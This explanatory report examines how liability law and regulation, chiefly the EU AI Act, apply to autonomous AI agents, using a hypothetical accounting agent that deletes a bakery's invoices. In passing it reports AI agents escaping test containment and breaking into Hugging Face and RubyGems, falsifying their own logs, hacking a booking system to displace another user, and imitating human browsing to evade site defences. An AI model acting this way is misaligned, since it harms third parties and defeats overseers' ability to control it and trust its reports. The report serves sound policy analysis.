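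In the United States, courts are still working out how product liability applies to AI. In *Agentic AI Part II*, Frankfurt Kurnit expects claims that vendors failed to warn customers about the risks of autonomous operation, but suggests that negligence may become the main basis for claims because it is flexible. The software company might answer a failure-to-warn claim by pointing to a line in its manual that recommends backups.

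### Why an AI agent is not a legal agent

A legal agent acts for a principal, by agreement and under the principal's control, and owes the principal loyalty, care and obedience. The agent's acts bind the principal if they fall within the authority the principal gave or appeared to give. An agent who harms a third party can also be personally liable.

Software cannot be an agent in the legal sense because it cannot consent to the relationship, owe duties or pay damages. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law from 2006, states that a computer program can be neither a principal nor an agent. It treats programs as instruments of the people who use them.

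This can leave the bakery worse off than if a person had made the mistake. An employer is vicariously liable for wrongs that its employees commit at work, even if it trained and supervised them well. If a human bookkeeper had carelessly deleted the invoices, the firm would therefore have had to pay. Whittaker explains that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system, because it is not a legal person. To claim outside its contract, the bakery would have to show that the firm or one of its human staff had been careless.

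English law has an exception for duties that an organisation cannot delegate. A hospital trust that uses another company's diagnostic tool could be liable for a fault that harms a patient, even if the trust took all reasonable steps. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) notes that the taskforce expanded its discussion of these duties in the final statement. Courts have mostly applied them to vulnerable people, such as patients and pupils, so a business customer could not rely on the exception.

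The comparison with human agents is still useful for designing and supervising AI agents. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt uses it to identify four problems with delegating work: the agent knows things the principal does not, it has discretion, it may not be loyal, and it may delegate further. All four have equivalents in the deleted-records case. The firm could not see why the agent considered the folder a duplicate. The instruction to "tidy" let the agent decide what to delete. If the software company had trained the agent to finish tasks quickly, the agent might have cut corners the firm would not have accepted. A subagent could have deleted the records without receiving the firm's full instructions.

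Kolt doubts that the usual remedies will work as well on software. An employer can offer a bookkeeper a bonus, check the work, and dismiss or sue the bookkeeper for carelessness. An AI agent has no salary to lose, its decisions are hard to interpret, and it may delete thousands of files before anyone checks. Kolt therefore calls for new technical and legal measures that make agents' activities visible and establish who is liable for them. At the accounting firm, a written limit on the agent's authority would help only if the harness enforced it, for example by blocking the deletion of any file without a backup.

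### Unchanged duties and remaining gaps

UK regulators have told firms not to expect an exemption for agents. On 30 October 2026, the four members of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which oversee competition, finance, data protection and communications, published *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), a joint statement on how existing law applies to personal AI agents. In November, the DRCF wrote to ministers setting out what the regulators expect of firms that launch such products (DRCF, 2026).

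An agent's autonomy does not reduce the duties of the business that deploys it. The competition regulator applied this principle to consumer law in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (CMA, 2026), which states that a business is responsible for an AI agent "in the same way you are responsible for what an employee does", even if another company designed or supplied the agent. Breaking consumer law can lead to a fine of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. When Meta launched Muse in the UK on 24 November, the CMA (2026) confirmed that the same rules applied to it.

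This principle would benefit a private client of the accounting firm but not the bakery, which is a business. The difference between an employee and an AI system still matters in negligence law.

*When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026), published on the website Just Security, argues that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for the developers of AI models. The case of the deleted records supports this. The accounting firm can owe the bakery the full 40,000 euros while the company that trained the model owes nothing, even if better training would have been the cheapest way to prevent the mistake for thousands of customers. If the accounting firm goes bankrupt, the bakery may have nobody else to sue.

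The regulators and Rossini can both be right, because a rule can be clear about deployers but largely not cover model developers. The gap is narrower when a developer runs the agents itself, as OpenAI did in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, because the developer is then also the deployer.

Srinivasan (2026) sees another gap when responsibility does not follow a simple chain from developer to deployer to user, and proposes that lawmakers require systems for tracing agents' actions. These would help the bakery show what happened, but a court would still have to decide which of several careless companies should pay.

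According to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), the White House wants lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, but experts doubt that current US law covers agents that go beyond what anyone intended. Relying on lawsuits works only if the people harmed can win them, so any gaps in the law matter more under this policy than under strong regulation.

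### Proposals for closing the gaps

Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) identifies a central dispute over whether companies should be liable for all harm their agents cause or only when they failed to take reasonable precautions. The table applies the main proposals to the bakery's 40,000 euros.

| Rule | Who compensates the bakery | Who bears the cost in the end |
|---|---|---|
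| Present law, in most cases | The accounting firm | The firm, except for up to 2,400 euros from the software company |
| Strict liability for whoever runs the model | The model's developer, if the model runs on its servers; the firm, if it runs an open model itself | The same party, unless it raises its prices |
| Liability by degree of control | The firm and both companies, in shares | Each pays its share |
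| Compulsory insurance | The firm's insurer | Insured firms, through premiums, and anyone the insurer can sue |
| Agents trained to refuse unlawful acts | Nobody, if the agent refuses to delete the records | Otherwise, the same as under present law |

*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a forum post, proposes making whoever runs a model responsible for everything it does, under criminal as well as civil law. This would give AI companies a reason to invest in safeguards even where nobody could prove negligence, and a company could not escape by switching to an open model. The strongest objection is that other people may be better placed to prevent the harm. Suppose that a backup costs the accounting firm 500 euros a year and cuts the yearly chance of losing the records from 3% to 0.5%:

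```
yearly cost without a backup = 0.03 · 40,000         = 1,200 euros
yearly cost with a backup    = 0.005 · 40,000 + 500  = 700 euros
```

A firm that has to pay for lost records will buy the backup. If the model's developer always pays, the firm saves 500 euros by not buying it, but the total cost rises by 500 euros. Letting the developer recover money from careless customers would restore some of the incentive to buy the backup, but the parties would again have to argue about who was at fault.

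Dividing liability by how much control each party had would give each a reason to fix what it can. *Acting with AI* argues against treating every harm as the act of a single responsible party. interface points to a precedent in the UK's Automated Vehicles Act, which moves liability from the person in the car to the manufacturer or software developer once the vehicle is autonomous enough. If a court attributed 60% of the control to the accounting firm, 30% to the software company and 10% to the model's developer, they would pay 24,000, 12,000 and 4,000 euros of the 40,000 total.

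Nobody can measure such percentages precisely, and companies can manipulate the signs of control. A software company could add approval requests that users click through without reading, then argue that the users were in control. The bakery might also have to sue three companies to get its money. Lawmakers could avoid that by making the firm pay in full first, then letting it recover the other two companies' shares despite any cap in its contracts. This seems the best of the liability rules for the bakery's case, because the bakery gets paid without having to work out how the agent was built, and the other two companies still bear part of the cost.

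Compulsory insurance would protect the bakery even if the accounting firm went bankrupt. UK law already requires motor insurers to compensate people injured by a self-driving vehicle, after which the insurer can pursue whoever was responsible. Insurers could charge less for agents with narrow permissions, good logs and tested backups. But they have little past data to set premiums, and many customers may suffer the same failure at once. Suppose 10,000 firms each have a 1% chance of a 40,000-euro loss in a year. If the losses are independent, insurers can expect about 100 claims, or 4 million euros. If the only risk is one faulty model update that would hit every firm, there is a 99% chance of no claims and a 1% chance of 400 million euros in claims. The average is the same in both cases, but a 400-million-euro bill might bankrupt an insurer that could easily pay 4 million.

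Training agents to refuse unlawful acts could prevent harm instead of compensating for it afterwards. Osmond and Jego describe a version by Maas and Olasunkanmi, in which agents would generally follow instructions loyally but refuse to violate a treaty. Developers would have to train agents to obey the law, but they have little financial incentive to do this well unless they are liable when their agents break it. An agent also has to understand the facts before it can apply the law. Many countries require businesses to keep accounting records for several years, so deleting the only copy might be unlawful, but deleting a duplicate is not. The agent thought the folder was a duplicate, so it would have seen no reason to refuse.

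The proposal suits cases where the method is plainly illegal. Axios reports that an Australian user asked an agent to get them into a sold-out fitness class, and that the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. An agent trained to refuse to commit computer crimes should have told the user that the class was full instead.

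## Whether agents need rules of their own

If a company's agent hacks a booking system, laws written decades before AI agents existed can apply to the company. Some regulators and lawyers conclude that agents need no special rules. Others argue that existing AI rules focus on models and fixed purposes, and so do not address what makes an agent dangerous.

One argument for relying on existing law is that it applies broadly. Hacking, fraud, breach of contract and misuse of personal data are unlawful whatever tool a company uses, and a law that names no technology will still apply to new ones. Agents also change faster than statutes. For example, a law passed in early 2026 might have required coding agents to ask permission before every command. That safeguard is weak, and Claude Code stopped using it by default within months. The law would also have had to define "agent", and a firm could design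 its product to fall outside the definition.

The case for special rules starts with the fact that a model that is harmless in a chat window can be dangerous with a payment card, yet a rule about models treats both uses alike. A rule tied to a product's purpose also fits agents poorly, because users can give an agent a new purpose with every request. *The AI Agent Index* adds that testing the model alone is not enough, since the risk also depends on the agent's tools and level of autonomy, and one developer often controls only some of these. On this view, knowing that the law applies to an agent helps little if nobody knows which permissions it should have had.

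The EU's AI Act is a good test of both arguments because it is detailed and binding, and legislators finished it in June 2024, before most of today's agents existed.

### How an agent fits the AI Act

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with "varying levels of autonomy" and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as decisions, that can influence "physical or virtual environments". An agent easily fits this definition because it infers its next tool call from its context, and the call can change a hotel's records. The definition excludes a thermostat or trading program that follows only fixed rules written by people.

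The AI Act does not mention agents. European Commission officials conclude in a guidance note, *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, that the Act's definitions of AI systems and of general-purpose models are "sufficient to cover AI agents", though they call their thinking on agents preliminary.

The main duties fall on two kinds of organisation. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. In the example of the deleted invoices, the software company is the agent's provider and the accounting firm is the deployer. The company that trained the model has separate duties as a model provider. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a deployer doesn't need technical control of a system, as long as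 it decides how to use it and for what purpose. People who use an agent for private purposes, such as booking a holiday, are not deployers, so the provider of a consumer product carries nearly all the duties.

### Intended purpose

The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These are either safety components of products such as machines, or systems with a purpose on the Act's list, which includes ranking job applicants and deciding who gets credit. Classification depends on the intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents.

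This raises a difficulty for an agent that a company sells for "any office task". The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) propose that if a provider presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's purpose includes those uses, which makes it high-risk. Excluding such uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows the agent sorting job applications. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that the draft also treats linked agents as one system when they serve a high-risk purpose together, so a provider cannot avoid the high-risk classification by dividing the work among subagents.

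These interpretations support the case for relying on existing law, since officials adapted the Act to agents without amending it. However, the guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice could read the Act differently.

Intended purpose is still a poor guide to what an agent can damage. Compare two hypothetical products:

| | Applicant-ranking agent | Database-tidying agent |
|---|---|---|
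| Purpose on the high-risk list | Yes | No |
| Can delete files | No | Yes |
| Can send messages or pay | No | Yes |
| Strict duties on logs and oversight | Yes | No |

The classification makes sense for protecting applicants from unfair decisions. But only the agent on the right could destroy a bakery's invoices, and the Act would not require its provider to build in logs or a way to stop it.

A deployer can also easily change an agent's purpose. If the change makes an ordinary system high-risk, the deployer takes on the provider's duties, including technical documentation and a formal assessment. Such a change usually takes engineering work with conventional software, but an employee might make it with an agent by typing "rank these 200 applicants". A small firm could therefore take on these duties without noticing. A provider could prevent this by making the agent decline such tasks, which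 would be more reliable than asking every employee to know which uses are high-risk.

### Human oversight

Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to interpret the output, override it and stop the system. Deployers must assign this oversight to competent people. The Act also mentions automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much.

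The Act's oversight requirement is flexible enough to still apply if agents work differently in future. It does not require approval of every tool call, so a provider could offer review of whole plans instead. Claude Code's users rejected plans far more often than single commands. An automatic reviewer could help, but would probably not meet the requirement alone, because the Act requires oversight by people.

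The flexibility also gives providers little direction. A firm could comply on paper by adding a button that employees press without reading. Technical standards and guidance could rule that out, and there is time for them even if they are late, because EU legislators have postponed the duties for systems on the high-risk list from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for safety components of products to 2 August 2028.

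### Telling people that they are dealing with AI

Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. The Commission's guidelines name agents as an example of such systems.

An agent may deal with people who never chose to use it, such as a hotel clerk who receives its email. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the draft guidelines extended the duty to anyone the agent is likely to meet while working. A provider could not satisfy it by putting a sentence in the product manual or by calling the agent an "assistant".

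AAIF, a foundation that looks after shared software for agents, points out that the duty does not cover an agent that only talks to another machine. When Meta's Muse loaded Amazon's pages without identifying itself, it was communicating with a web server, so this part of the Act does little to support Amazon's complaint about unidentified agents.

### The powers over general-purpose models

A separate part of the Act covers general-purpose models, the kind underlying most agents. Providers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, must evaluate and secure them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A model's autonomy and its use of tools can count towards this classification, which partly answers the complaint that rules for models ignore tools. But these duties apply to the model's developer, and usually not to a company that builds an agent on someone else's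 model.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate models and restrict their sale. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

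The first test is likely to involve OpenAI and Anthropic. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies had voluntarily sent documents about their agents' break-ins, but that the AI Office found these insufficient. The Office then sent formal requests. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, it asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether this affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since.

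On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the investigations could open in December or slip to January. As of 6 December, the Commission had confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. It has not found that either company broke the law.

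### Is testing before release exempt?

The break-ins happened during tests, so the companies' best defence may be Article 2(8), which Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, quotes in its analysis of the Act. It excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model or system before a company places it on the market or puts it into service. Placing it on the market means first making it available in the EU, and putting it into service means its first use for its intended purpose.

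Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises a dispute over whether the EU AI Act applies to an agent that escapes from a test, drawing on what both sides told Euronews. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes. A Commission official agreed that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but argued that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. The Commission reportedly compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

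Scannell's reading fits the wording better. An agent that breaks into a company affects the market, but its developer has not offered anyone a product. The comparison with a virus is a good reason to have a rule about escapes, but it does not show that legislators wrote one.

The Commission has a stronger argument for models that a company later sells. It told Soares (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026) that the duty to control systemic risks covers a model's whole life, from the start of its main training run. On that reading, a careless test could show that the company's risk assessment was inadequate, even if the test itself was exempt. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the planned investigations see the incidents similarly.

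This does not obviously work for a model that a company never releases. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) notes that an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in, and argues that such models may still fall under the Act. Apollo Research argues that a company deploys a system when its own staff start to use it, which would end the exemption. If that is right, a model that already writes code for its developer's engineers is covered, but one that has only run tests is not.

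The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A regulator might try to treat a run with an open internet connection as such testing, although the Act's rules on it are about planned trials and most of these runs reached real companies by mistake.

Even if the Commission wins the argument, its powers may not suit the problem. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can respond to a market restriction by saying it has shut down the model and now uses another. Pandit suggests regulators could instead require limits on internet access until a provider has fixed its safety problems. Such a rule about permissions would carry over to the next model.

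### What other governments have done

Singapore published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* on 22 January 2026, and Raji and Bashir knew of no other formal framework devoted to agents. It advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and data before deployment, choose the points at which a person must approve an action, test and monitor the agent, and tell users what they are responsible for. These measures are close to what supporters of special rules want, but the framework is voluntary, so an organisation that ignores it faces no penalty unless it breaks a law.

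NIST, the US standards institute, has taken a technical approach. In January 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked for information on securing agents. In February, it launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which includes work on how agents identify themselves and prove what they are allowed to do. NIST's standards are voluntary, but government buyers and courts sometimes treat such standards as a measure of good practice.

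Binding American rules come mainly from the states and from older federal law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The biggest developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. As enacted, the law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so a developer could argue that the law did not require a report. However, another part of the definition covers some models that deceive their developers.

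In the United States, the quicker response has come through older laws. Bot Mutiny reports that the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, has demanded safety documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that a non-profit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law. Neither step required a definition of an agent. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

The UK also relies on existing law, as its four digital regulators explained in their joint statement. Data protection law binds any organisation whose agent handles personal data, and gives people safeguards when software alone makes significant decisions about them. The Information Commission, which enforces this law, has used enquiries and a call for evidence to learn more about agents. These may lead to guidance but create no new duties by themselves.

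China has binding rules on AI services rather than on agents specifically. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services that generate content for the public in mainland China. The measures do not cover organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public, so an internal test would fall outside them, much as Scannell argues it does in the EU. Rules in force since September 2025 require labels on AI-generated content.

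| Instrument | Binding? | On whom | How it treats agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, in stages to 2028 | Providers and deployers | No separate category; guidance applies the general definitions |
| Singapore's framework | No | Organisations that use agents | Entirely about them |
| NIST's initiative | No | Nobody; firms may adopt the standards | Security and identity of agents |
| California's 2025 law | Yes | Developers of the largest models | Through the model |
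| UK data protection law | Yes | Organisations using personal data | Same duties as for other software |
| China's 2023 measures | Yes | Public generative AI services | Through the content they generate |

The instruments written specifically for agents are voluntary, and the binding ones apply to models, purposes, personal data or content. Legislators could write binding rules that cover agents by basing duties on what software is allowed to do. For example, a law could require a log and a stop control for any software that can delete records or spend money without a person approving each action. This would cover the database-tidying agent, and also an insurer's fixed workflow that pays claims. The law would not need to define an agent, so it would not date quickly. But it would be too broad without exemptions or a threshold, such as the value at stake, because ordinary payroll software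 also moves money.

### What developers disclose

Anyone writing such a rule would have little public safety information to work from. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information on each of the 30 products in the 2025 AI Agent Index, and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries (56%). Developers publish much more about their products in general. Only 17% of all 1,350 entries in the index, which also cover matters such as price and features, were empty.

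Only four of the 30 agents had their own system cards, documents in which developers report a system's risks and tests. The developers of 25 published no internal safety results, and 23 had no third-party testing. Twenty-one were not documented as telling people by default that they are dealing with AI.

An empty entry means the researchers found no public information, but the developer may have run tests without publishing them. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies sent substantive comments. The survey covers products only up to 31 December 2025, and the project's website still carried that edition in mid-2026. The EU's disclosure duty has since taken effect, so the figure of 21 in particular may be out of date.

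### Identifiers

An identifier is a signal that shows a website or a person which agent they are dealing with. It could have let Amazon recognise Muse at once and helped the owners of the German wiki trace the posts to OpenAI. It would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because intruders can omit it. Identifiers are most useful for agents whose developers want them to behave well.

Any program can copy a name, so the identifier needs a cryptographic signature and someone has to run a register of valid ones. The expense is small for a large developer but may burden a volunteer project. Identifiers also face some resistance, since *The AI Agent Index* found that some agents imitate human browsing to get past websites' defences.

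Shops could use identifiers to shut out rivals' agents, as the dispute over Muse suggests. Identifiers could also put privacy at risk. If an identifier names the user, or has the same number everywhere, shops could combine their records and follow one person's purchases across the web. An identifier that names only the product and its developer avoids most of this risk, and a court could still order the developer to reveal the user after a crime.

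### Activity logs

With a log of the agent's tool calls, the bakery could have seen who gave each instruction, what the agent deleted and whether anyone approved the deletion. The harness has to write the log, because an agent can falsify its own account, as some agents did in the Hugging Face case.

A large developer can store its logs cheaply, but it has far more of them than people could read. Software therefore has to pick out the suspicious runs, and it will miss some.

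Logs are also a privacy risk. An agent that sorts a mailbox leaves copies of medical and financial messages in its log, so someone who steals the log may be able to read them without access to the mailbox. The AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, while data protection law limits how long organisations may keep personal data they no longer need. One compromise is to keep the list of the agent's actions longer than the text it read. A developer that stores its customers' logs also learns how their businesses work, which is a problem if it sells competing services.

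### Permission limits

If the harness had blocked the agent from deleting any file without a backup, the bakery's invoices would have been saved, whatever the agent believed about duplicates. Such limits do not depend on an employee paying attention or on the model reasoning well. They can still fail, as when OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed environment, but most agents are not trying to escape.

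The main drawback of limits on agents is that they make the agents less useful, and someone also has to choose sensible limits for each job. Large firms have staff to do this, but a small accounting firm will probably accept the default settings. Rules about defaults would therefore protect more people than rules about which options are available.

Tight permissions usually improve privacy, since an agent cannot leak data it has no access to. But companies that control an operating system or a payment network could harm competition by citing security to deny other firms' agents the access they give their own. Requiring them to apply the same conditions to all agents would reduce this risk, but regulators would have to check whether a company's technical reasons for refusing access were genuine.

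### Ways to stop an agent

A stop control limits harm only after someone notices it. Suppose a faulty refund agent wrongly pays out 50 euros 20 times a minute:

```
loss = rate × amount × (time to notice + time to stop)
     = 20 × 50 × (30 + 1) = 31,000 euros
```

In this case, it takes 30 minutes to notice the fault and one minute to stop the agent. Stopping the agent instantly would save 1,000 euros, while noticing the fault in five minutes would save 25,000. A stop button therefore needs an alarm, but even that may not be enough, since OpenAI's staff received an alert before the Hugging Face break-in and let the test continue.

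A stop control is inexpensive, so it is hard to excuse the four autonomous products in the Index that have no documented way to stop them. Stopping an agent at the wrong moment can do damage, as it would have if the Hamburg agent had been stopped after booking a room but before booking a train, so the design should also specify what happens to unfinished work. A developer that can stop customers' agents remotely gains power over their businesses, and it may also have to read their private data for the monitoring that triggers the alarm.

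### Tests of the whole agent

A safety test of the language model alone could not have shown that the accounting firm's agent had no backup rule. To find this, a tester would have had to run the model in its harness, with delete access, on a database containing files that look like duplicates. For the incidents at Anthropic and Google, checking whether the test machines were connected to the internet would have been more useful than any test of the model.

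Agents can be configured in so many ways that testing every combination would take too long. A product with five possible models, four sets of tools and three levels of autonomy has 60 configurations. METR needs at least a week or two to test a single model, so at that pace one team would need more than a year to test all 60, and by then the models would be out of date. Testers can instead start with the configuration that has the broadest permissions, and repeat the test when a provider adds a tool that can delete data, make payments or send messages.

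A heavy testing requirement would favour large companies over new firms, because large companies can spread the cost over many customers. Shared tests for common tools would reduce that advantage. Testing on copies of real mailboxes would expose private messages, but using invented data can avoid this. Many of the recent break-ins happened during tests, so the tests also need containment.

### Incident reporting

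OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in led Anthropic to find its own cases. Soares writes that OpenAI's models got out of a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a public software library, and that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit the report the AI Act required. Reporting that incident could have prompted other companies to check their set-ups before July.

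Deciding what to report is the difficult part. Limiting the duty to deaths and injuries would miss most of these cases, but requiring a report for every blocked command would overwhelm an office with 36 model evaluators. A reasonable threshold would be any unauthorised access to someone else's system, whether or not it did damage. For high-risk systems, the Commission has draft guidance on what counts as a serious incident and when a provider becomes aware of one, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank.

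Incident reports can also do harm if they describe a fault that attackers can still use or contain the data of the people affected. A company that expects lawsuits also has a reason to write as little as possible. A regulator could keep the full report confidential at first and publish a short account once the fault is repaired. The owners of the affected system should be told about the intrusion immediately, because they may not have noticed it.
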